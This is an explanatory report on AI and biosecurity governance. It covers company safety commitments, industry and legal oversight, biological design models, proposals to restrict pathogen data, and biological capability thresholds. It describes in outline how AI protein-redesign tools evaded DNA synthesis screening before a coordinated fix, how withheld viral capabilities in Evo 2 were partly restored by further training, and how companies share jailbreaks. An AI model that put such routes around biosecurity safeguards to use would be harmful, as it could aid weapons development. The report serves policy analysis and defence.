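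A low score means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. This limitation matters most for weight security, where describing defences in detail may help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that every indicator for weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much harm.

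High scores need similar caution. The indicators count equally, so a point for education programmes is worth as much as one for red-teaming across all the dangerous areas. The study also had no baseline, so a company could get a point for something it would have done anyway. Some promises, such as "protecting children", were so vague that almost any relevant programme would satisfy them. The evidence is now two years old. The study is a good guide to how accountable the companies had made themselves by the end of 2024, but a much weaker one to how safe their practices were then, let alone now.

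### Do companies keep the promises that suit them?

The scores may be uneven because companies keep the promises that also serve their business. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Some of the results support this. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only five published safety evaluations that met the standard. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had adequate resources or authority, and a strong safety team can delay a launch. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

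Self-interest does not explain other results well. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so a selfish company would guard them carefully. Rewards for people who report flaws are fairly cheap and improve the product. Yet these two commitments had the lowest scores of all. Secrecy could explain the low score for weights, but not the one for rewards, which a company has to advertise for them to work.

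Self-interest does not fully explain the companies' record, and poor targeting of the commitments explains some of the rest. The White House asked much the same of every signatory, including companies that largely did not develop models and so had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments vary with a company's role. Self-interest probably predicts what companies publish better than what they do in private, but a study of public documents can only test its effect on what they publish. If so, governments should specify the evidence they want, particularly where the results might embarrass a company or delay a product.

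### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum still had these six members in June 2026, when its executive director testified to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer remained outside it, including Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments. The Forum is an industry-funded non-profit with a policy against lobbying.

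Much of the Forum's biosecurity work is agreeing on methods. Companies that test for biological risk in different ways cannot easily compare results, and a threshold means little if nobody agrees how to measure whether a model has crossed it. Between December 2024 and July 2025 the Forum published briefs on how to evaluate models for biological risk, how much detail to report, where to set thresholds and which safeguards to use. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) also recommends measures in wider society, since safeguards on a model cannot prevent all misuse. In July 2026 the Forum turned to AI agents that operate specialised biological tools. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a tool together may have dangerous capabilities that are not apparent when a company tests either alone.

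The Forum also funds AI security research and evaluations. Meserole puts the total at more than $10 million, which is very little for companies of this size. Some of the money went towards a benchmark of virology knowledge from SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity group. *Latest from the FMF* also announced a large laboratory study of novices, funded jointly by the Forum and Sentinel Bio. The description closely matches the randomised study of 153 people that found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. If it is the same study, the companies helped pay for some of the best evidence on the danger of their own products.

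In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information confidentially. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and information on who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as abilities that could help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

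The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared all three, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum planned a pilot to extend sharing to other frontier developers.

This sharing is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. But the Forum publishes no figures on how much its members share or how quickly. Its definition of a threat also focuses on attacks on the models, so it is less clear that a company would warn the others about a customer who lost access after asking a series of alarming biology questions through an ordinary account. That customer could then try another company, which is the problem the DNA companies set up the IGSC to prevent.

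Members have reason to be careful about sharing information with each other, because exchanges between rivals can attract antitrust suspicion. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what they may share. Sharing with governments is also voluntary. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes it as something a developer may do informally and by mutual agreement.

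### Which promises became law

The EU, California and New York have since made some of these promises compulsory for the largest developers. The EU did so through its AI Act, and California through SB 53, signed in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act was signed that December and amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
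| Who has the main duties | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and annual revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Managing severe risks | Evaluate models, assess risks and reduce them | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same as California |
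| Outside testing | Expected under the code of practice, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Much the same as California |
| Security of weights | Adequate cybersecurity for the model | Explain in the framework how the company protects unreleased weights | Much the same as California |
| Reporting incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
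| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, details how a developer can comply with the AI Act. It requires signatories to assess the risk that a model will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

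California's SB 53 has the clearest link to the Seoul commitments, because the state's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer fails to follow its published framework. In 2024, a company that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment. Companies still write their own frameworks, however, and can revise them if they publish the new version and their reasons. A developer that fears fines may therefore write a vaguer framework that is harder to violate.

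The penalties differ far more than the duties. California can fine a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million for a single violation, while the EU can fine it up to $300 million. The American fines are too small to deter a company that expects to gain much from a violation, although a public finding that it ignored its own safety rules could cost it more than the fine.

Several promises have not become law. None of the three laws requires developers to warn each other about jailbreaks or dangerous users, or to pay outsiders who find flaws. The June 2026 executive order's framework for government access to new models is formally voluntary. A December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, which leaves the California and New York laws open to challenge.

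Developers pay for their own testing and security, so they face much the same free-rider problem as DNA providers. A law that binds every large developer reduces this problem, but a company below the law's thresholds, or outside the market it covers, can still gain by doing less.

### Did voluntary promises help or delay the law?

The main argument that the commitments helped is that later rules resemble them. The White House described its commitments as a step towards a legal regime, and California now requires by law the safety framework that companies first accepted as a group at Seoul. By the time legislators acted, the larger developers had frameworks, staff to run them and some experience of what was practical. Companies can more easily accept a law that requires what they already do. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has led international reviews of AI safety, welcomed the Seoul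 promises in 2024 but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

This case is weaker for the EU. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments, so the promises cannot have prompted it. At most, they influenced the later provisions on general-purpose models and the details of the code.

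Wang and colleagues, however, warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and finds that voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design, even though they are the system now in place for the most capable models. The history of DNA synthesis is also discouraging, since federal screening guidance was voluntary in 2010 and still voluntary when HHS revised it in 2023.

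Events in Washington in 2026 offer more direct evidence of delay, because the prospect of self-regulation gave officials a reason to wait. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (Li Jia, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting by the news site The Information, adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

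But Li Jia attributes the order's stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies had both signed the White House commitments. The promises themselves did not stop it. Meta and OpenAI had also opposed California's stricter bill in 2024, after making their promises. Open lobbying is a simpler explanation for the lack of federal law than false reassurance. The commitments probably did more to shape the laws that passed than to block others, although nobody can know what Congress would have done without them.

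The three companies are now working to create a standards body without the government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026. The companies hope to launch the body, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. They are modelling it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, certify outside auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments.

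These plans address some of the main faults that Wang and colleagues found, especially the vague wording and the lack of independent checks. But they are weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business and is supervised by a federal agency. The companies have not said what powers their authority would have, and Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

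## Biological design models: withheld data, open release and joint disclosure

The promises that OpenAI, Google and the other large developers made for general-purpose AI barely cover biological design models. University laboratories make most of these models, and many release them for anyone to download, which rules out most of the safeguards a chatbot company can use. The laboratories can still leave dangerous data out of training. Governments can restrict the data itself, and DNA providers can screen orders.

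### How these models differ from chatbots

The user of a biological design model supplies biological data, such as the shape that a new protein should have, rather than the written request a chatbot takes. Instead of a written answer, the model might return a sequence that it predicts will fold into that shape, or a score for how well a mutated protein is likely to work.

The output of biological design models is hard to police. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist who works on protein design, compares these models to image generators. Both produce something new on a given theme, but while a person can see that a picture is objectionable, nobody can reliably judge a protein sequence by looking at it. When a request contains only biological data, a classifier also has no words to check for signs of bad intent.

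The models are also fairly small. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Their largest training runs use about a hundredth as much computing power as those for frontier models, so laws based on computing power tend to miss them. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data holds the field back more than a shortage of computing power does.

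Epoch AI found 1,196 AI models for biology released since September 2024, including some frontier language models. Universities made the vast majority, followed by research institutes and then companies. Companies made a much larger share of the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable. Drug companies may also have models they have never publicly described.

Open release is normal partly because academics publish their tools so that others can check and extend them. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database, 253 in all, adapt an existing model, and 58 of those build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Developers published the code for running 58 percent of the models, the training data for 46 percent and the weights for only 23 percent. The field is therefore less open than its reputation suggests, but developers restricted just 3.8 percent of the models to access through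 an interface they control.

### The 2024 commitments on protein design

In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* recounts that the discussions led to a public statement in March 2024. Within a week, 154 scientists had signed it, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). By April 2025 it had 186 signatories, including the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold and scientists from EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute, two of the best-known developers. GeekWire reported that nobody from Google DeepMind was among the early signers and that the company pointed to its own AI principles. Two of its scientists had signed by April 2025.

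The statement, Responsible Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), contains ten promises. The signatories agreed, among other things, to:

- buy synthetic DNA only from providers that follow industry-standard screening practices
- help to improve that screening
- keep evaluating their own software and try to reduce any meaningful risks
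- review the field's risks at regular, secure meetings
- report concerning research practices

The promise to buy DNA from providers that screen is the most useful, because it sends business to those providers and anyone with access to a laboratory's purchase records could check it. The promise to evaluate software is much looser. The statement's guiding principles give developers a duty to assess and reduce risks before they share software widely, but the promise itself lists testing before release and limiting the release of a risky model only as possible measures, and each signatory decides what is appropriate.

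The statement also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a model. The signatories hold that decisions about release should start from scientific openness, and that developers should limit access only where they have identified a meaningful risk that they cannot resolve. They add that nobody should overstate risks or use them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science. This position is reasonable for a field whose tools are mostly harmless, but a developer who neglects the duty to look for risks will not identify any, and so will have no grounds under the statement to limit access.

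Nobody enforces the commitments in the statement, which names no body to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking them. The scientists signed as individuals, and UW Medicine notes that their signatures do not imply their institutions' endorsement. A follow-up meeting in January 2025 produced recommended actions for scientists, policy practitioners and funding bodies, which Twist Bioscience's *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* summarises. Of these groups, funders are probably the best placed to enforce the commitments, because they could make them a condition of a grant.

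### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute both took a more specific precaution, which was to withhold data about dangerous organisms from their models during training.

EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 is a model that designs proteins. Chan and colleagues report that in one test it produced a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known one. The company excluded certain sequences of viruses and other pathogens from the training data for the version that anyone can download. It can use other safeguards as well for the version it hosts itself.

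Evo 2, an open model from the non-profit Arc Institute, works with DNA at the scale of whole genomes. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life, but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. They did so on ethical and safety grounds, and to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

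Leaving out viral data made both models worse at virology. ESM3 did noticeably less well on virus-related benchmarks, according to Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. The developers intended this, since a model with little information about human viruses is of little help in designing one. But it also makes the models less useful for developing vaccines and antiviral drugs. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that the most competitive AI systems are trained on all the data available. A developer who leaves data out may therefore fall behind competitors who include it.

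The precaution is also fairly easy to undo once a model is public. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on the missing kind of data, if that data is available. Researchers who tried this with Evo 2 recovered some of the ability its developers had withheld. Chan and colleagues call this ability modest, but conclude that filtering the training data is not enough by itself. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general-purpose AI agents may increasingly help people restore capabilities that a developer removed. Leaving data out therefore adds work for someone who wants to misuse an open model and will probably deter people with little skill or patience, but it would be unwise to rely on it against a capable team.

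Evo 2 remains a powerful model even without the missing genomes. In August 2026 a team at Stanford University reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes this as the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature. Chan and colleagues describe what appears to be the same line of research, in which Evo and Evo 2 generated complete genomes and laboratory tests yielded 16 working viruses. All were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people.

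This is the clearest evidence so far that an AI model can design a whole working virus, which is much harder than designing one protein. It is still some way from the danger that most worries biosecurity experts. Later analysis found that Evo 2's working designs stay close to natural sequences. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that worked in laboratory tests.

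### How many models have any safeguard

Few developers take even the precautions that EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute took. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2 percent of the models in its database, or about 38 of 1,196. More than half of those were frontier language models, nearly all of which have safeguards. Among the remaining biological models, the share was 1.4 percent, or about 17 models. About 11 of the 17 had safety training after their main training, six were trained on data that excluded dangerous sequences, and one had filters on requests or results, so at least one model must have combined two methods. Developers documented a risk assessment before release for 2.5 percent of all the models, and most of those were also frontier language models.

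These figures may be slightly too low. Epoch AI used language models to extract data from published papers, and people then checked every safeguard the language models found. This check removes false reports of safeguards, but it does not find safeguards that the language models missed or that developers never wrote about. A low figure is also less alarming than it seems, because many of the biological models are for tasks such as searching for drug molecules and may need no safeguard against biological weapons.

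RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British one, assessed 57 leading AI biological tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning that they should be examined more closely. Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5 percent) were fully open. The assessment found no correlation between how dangerous a tool could be and how hard it was to obtain.

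If developers were quietly holding back the riskiest tools, there should have been such a correlation. Its absence suggests that the 2024 commitments had not made caution normal. It does not prove that anyone broke them, since many developers never signed and a signatory may have judged a tool safe enough to release. RAND is now building a public observatory to track new tools, along with a calculator that developers can use to assess their own. Using the calculator will be voluntary, and RAND says the result will not serve as a safety certificate.

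### The proposal to restrict the data

A developer who wants to leave out dangerous data has to guess which data is dangerous. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance on this exists. Even leaving out the right data achieves little if someone else can download it and add it to the model later.

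Pannu is one of the scientists and lawyers who proposed a different approach in *Science* in February 2026. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, want governments to control access to the riskiest data before it reaches the open internet. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea in connection with a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting at which scientists discussed safety rules for genetic engineering. The companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it:

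| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below. This covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people |
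| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms |

The controls would become stricter at each level. Database operators could verify users, log their downloads and limit how much they can download at once. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, in which scientists send their code to a secure computer and never receive a copy of the data. Staff check the results before releasing them, and a model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay in the environment. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers similar access to health records in England. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can handle the largest AI training runs.

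Open data has served biology very well, which is the most obvious objection to restricting it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and say that governments should be wary of restricting access to data. They reply that the restrictions would cover a small part of newly created data, and that legitimate researchers could still use it. Pannu objects to posting such data where anyone can download it anonymously. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controls on data would help open science in one respect, because developers have less reason to keep a model closed if the data needed to make an open model dangerous is hard to get. This is a good argument, and it should appeal to people who signed the 2024 commitments because they value openness.

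The start of the COVID-19 pandemic raises an objection that is harder to answer. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers used early data to choose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak. But *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a largely sympathetic essay from the University of Virginia, points out that an expert panel would have had to do this before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. Even a short wait could have delayed vaccines and tests. One solution would be to keep data on any newly emerging pathogen open until a panel decides to restrict it. That would let some dangerous data out, but a slow response to a real pandemic is probably the greater risk.

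The proposal also depends on the uncertain technical assumption that models need data on how viruses behave, as well as their sequences, to become seriously dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict aspects of viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this approach proves to work well in general. The restrictions also wouldn't affect data that is already public. They would mainly prevent future models from learning from richer data than exists now, so they would be more useful the earlier they began.

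Governments would have to pay for the secure computers, so the cost would not fall on the most careful developers. They would also have to organize their data first. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, describes US federal biological data as fragmented, with incompatible agreements between agencies, and proposes a single system with tiers of access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a Nuclear Threat Initiative framework, published in January 2026, that would apply tiers to biological AI tools as well, with access depending on each tool's risk. Such limits would come too late for tools that people have already downloaded.

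### Microsoft and the weakness in DNA screening

Because open models are so hard to control, a lot depends on the DNA providers that screen orders. Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, found that freely available AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that providers' screening software no longer reliably recognised them. They ran the experiment in 2023, entirely on computers, while preparing a case study for the autumn meeting of protein designers that Horvitz was organising with Baker, Arnold and Lynda Stuart.

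Horvitz and Wittmann then approached the leaders of two large DNA providers, Twist Bioscience and IDT, which confirmed the problem on their own systems. They also shared their paper quietly with a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One of the officials called the problem the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computing, a zero day is a flaw that defenders do not yet know about and so cannot prepare for.

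Horvitz consulted the head of Microsoft's security division, and the group decided to copy how software companies handle such flaws. They set up the equivalent of a computer emergency response team, a small group that coordinates the repair and controls who knows about the problem. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* lists members from Twist, IDT, RTX BBN, Battelle, Aclid, the University of Birmingham and IBBIS, the non-profit that offers free screening software. Jacob Beal of BBN, which makes screening software, took on the job of improving detection.

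Wittmann recalls that all the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. To find out whether it worked beyond the original case, the team tested the software on redesigned versions of 72 proteins and improved it further. The updated tools caught many more of the designs that were most likely to work like the original proteins, though that likelihood was itself a computer prediction. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked discreetly for ten months before the fix went out to DNA companies around the world.

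Members of the IGSC learned of the problem and details of the solution in about July 2024. James Diggans, who works for Twist and chairs the IGSC, says that members were grateful, and comforted that the team had told nobody else until it had an answer. However, the secrecy left most of the industry unaware of a weakness in its own defences for most of a year. This seems reasonable given that the companies could not have fixed the problem alone, but it would have looked much worse if someone had exploited the weakness in the meantime.

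### Who may see the details

The repair took much less time than the argument about what to publish. Wittmann estimates that the team spent one and a half to two years deciding what to include in the paper and how to release it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in preliminary form in December 2024, and *Science* published the final version in October 2025.

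Some of the experts they consulted thought that information like this should never be public, because misuse could be catastrophic. Others thought that nobody could build defences without it. The reviewers for *Science* understandably asked for some of the details that the team had held back, since reviewers are supposed to check the evidence.

The team asked whether publishing a detail would make it easier to do harm than it already was with public tools. Most of the material passed this test, and the final paper contains considerably more than the preliminary version. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, who spoke in January 2025 with some of the protein designers who had signed the 2024 commitments, said even the preliminary version had impressed them. They had read warnings about AI and biosecurity that had little data behind them, and found this one more convincing because it included some.

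The rest went to IBBIS, which controls access in three tiers. The first tier contains the redesigned sequences and the second adds the results of the screening tests. The third contains the software, for people who want to reproduce the study or build better screening systems.

IBBIS modelled its checks on the way DNA providers screen customers. Applicants need a reason for wanting the material, and either a link to a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Alexanian says most people who ask should be able to get it. IBBIS tells rejected applicants exactly why, and they can challenge the decision. The controls have no end date. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication, which it had not done before.

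This is a sensible compromise, and the right to an explanation is better than what many DNA customers get. But IBBIS has to judge whether a stranger's purpose is legitimate, which is the same difficulty that customer screening has. IBBIS is also not neutral, since Alexanian co-wrote the paper. That matters less when IBBIS is keeping dangerous people out than when it is deciding whether a critic of the study can see the evidence. Because the original tools are public, the controls can delay a determined expert but not stop one.

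### How far the software comparison goes

The process closely resembled the way software flaws are disclosed. An outsider found a flaw, told the affected companies privately, helped to repair it and published only after they had a fix. This also suited everyone's interests. Microsoft does not sell DNA, so the flaw did not embarrass it, and the providers got expert help with a problem that would have damaged them if they had first learned of it from the press.

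But a software company can usually identify the faulty lines of code and replace them. Diggans explains that the screening companies had no fixed list of new threats to add, because the AI tools could do the same to almost any protein of concern. The fix made screening more flexible but did not close the gap permanently. Alexanian expects the problem to return as models learn to design proteins that perform a given function but look less and less like anything in nature. Screening software would then have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, which is a difficult scientific problem.

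Software companies can also send updates directly to their customers, and Horvitz imagines biosecurity working like Windows Update. In DNA synthesis, however, the fix helps only the providers that screen. In 2024, no regulator checked whether those providers had installed the new version, and no one enforced any commitment to do so.

The response also depended on personal contacts. Horvitz could reach chief executives and White House officials, but a graduate student who found a similar flaw might not know whom to call. IBBIS wants to set up a regular channel through which AI developers, before publishing, can warn the people who need to respond. Diggans would like someone to repeat the whole study every six months, because the design tools it used were already two years old when the paper appeared. Regular tests would need steady funding, which should not depend on whichever company happens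 to be interested.

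## Anthropic and OpenAI: safeguards tied to biological capability

Universities release many biological design models for anyone to download, but Anthropic and OpenAI run their best models on servers they control. The companies can therefore add protections to a model, and both have published rules for when they will do so. In announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) calls these rules "if-then" commitments: if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company will apply the safeguards it has set for that threshold.

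A company that ties safeguards to capabilities in advance decides what protections a dangerous model would need before it has one to sell. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before 16 companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish such frameworks. By July 2025, every framework a frontier developer had released covered biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

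### The biological thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still the latest version listed on Anthropic's policy page (2026) on 2 December. OpenAI's wording comes from the April 2025 revision of its policy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
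|---|---|---|
| Threshold for known weapons | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | "High": the model gives people with basic relevant training enough meaningful help to create a known threat |
| What the company will do | Maintain or improve the protections it introduced in May 2025 | Have sufficient safeguards in place before release |
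| Threshold for novel weapons | The model can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human help |
| What the company will do | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat | Apply safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has defined them |

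Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", so both leave a lot to judgement. But OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines matter because a new model is often only slightly better than its rivals. A company that compared each model with those already on sale could find almost no uplift every time, while the help available to an attacker kept growing.

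Google DeepMind's framework has similar thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, and sets an early-warning point below each one. When a model's test results reach that point, the company prepares its response before the model reaches the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning point for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

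Anthropic first used its stronger protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It called the decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Experts from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the control group scored 25 percent and the Claude group scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's marker for ASL-3 was 2.8 times, which would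 have meant a score of 70 percent.

Opus 4 therefore fell short of the marker, but the margin of error was 13 points in either direction, so the model's real effect could easily have exceeded the marker. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, or 1.7 times the control group's score, and Anthropic left it under the company's ordinary protections.

Since October 2024, Anthropic's rules had also required stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well below the capability threshold. By May 2025, it could no longer show this for Opus 4.

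OpenAI faced a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks by itself. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. It did the same for GPT-5 in August.

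Both companies were right to act before they had proof, because a missing safeguard could contribute to a catastrophe, which is worse than the expense and user annoyance of an unnecessary one. Good studies also take so long that, as Anthropic notes, more powerful models are available by the time they finish. But acting on doubt made it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would lead governments and other companies to act, and it now admits that "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument to give them.

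### What the studies found

The evidence on uplift comes from three kinds of tests. Benchmarks measure a model's knowledge, planning trials measure whether the model helps people write better plans, and laboratory trials measure whether it helps them do the work.

AI models outscore experts on SecureBio's test of practical virology problems. Experts averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent in 2025 and Anthropic reports 48.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. High scores have made benchmarks less useful. Anthropic says that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is low, but that these results do not show that the risk is high either.

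The trials with people give a more mixed picture:

| Trial | Participants | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, planning, published 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 students | GPT-4 | Small gains in accuracy that were not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, laboratory pilot, 2024 | 8 people | A version of Claude | No sign of uplift |
| Anthropic, planning, 2025 | People with the internet, with or without Claude | Claude Opus 4 | 63 percent, against 25 percent for the control group |
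| Randomised laboratory study, published 2026 | 153 novices | Models from mid-2025 | 5.2 percent finished all the core tasks, against 6.6 percent for the control group |

In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. The trial is hard to compare directly with Anthropic's because the tasks and grading differed, but Anthropic's much larger effect is probably due in large part to better models. Opus 4 came out more than two years after GPT-4.

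All eight participants in Anthropic's laboratory pilot did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, may be less of a barrier than many experts think. However, the protocols were basic, and eight people are far too few to settle the question.

The study of 153 novices, which ran from June to August 2025, is the strongest test so far of whether a chatbot helps with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, then gave them tasks that together resembled part of a virology project.

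The study found no significant benefit, but it could not have detected a moderate effect on success because the work was too hard for nearly everyone. The percentages in the table represent about four people who succeeded in one group and five in the other. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the data are compatible with a small harm, no effect or a large benefit.

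These results differ largely because completing an experiment takes much more than a good plan. Even in the planning trial, every participant who used Opus 4 made at least one critical mistake that would have made the plan fail. Plans can score well on average and still contain an error that would ruin the experiment. A beginner may also not notice that an experiment has gone wrong, or may not know what to ask when it does.

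Both the laboratory study and Anthropic's planning trial tested older models. Anthropic stopped running the trial on its strongest models because it reserves that expensive test for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protections. Its February 2026 report uses results from Opus 4 to describe Opus 4.6. This is reasonable for deciding which safeguards to apply, since the strongest models get the stricter ones anyway, but nobody outside the company can see how much uplift has grown as a result. The laboratory study is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

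### The 2026 models

In February 2026 Anthropic was still unsure whether its best models had crossed the threshold for known weapons, writing that they "potentially" had. It rated the risk that remained with safeguards in place as very low but not negligible.

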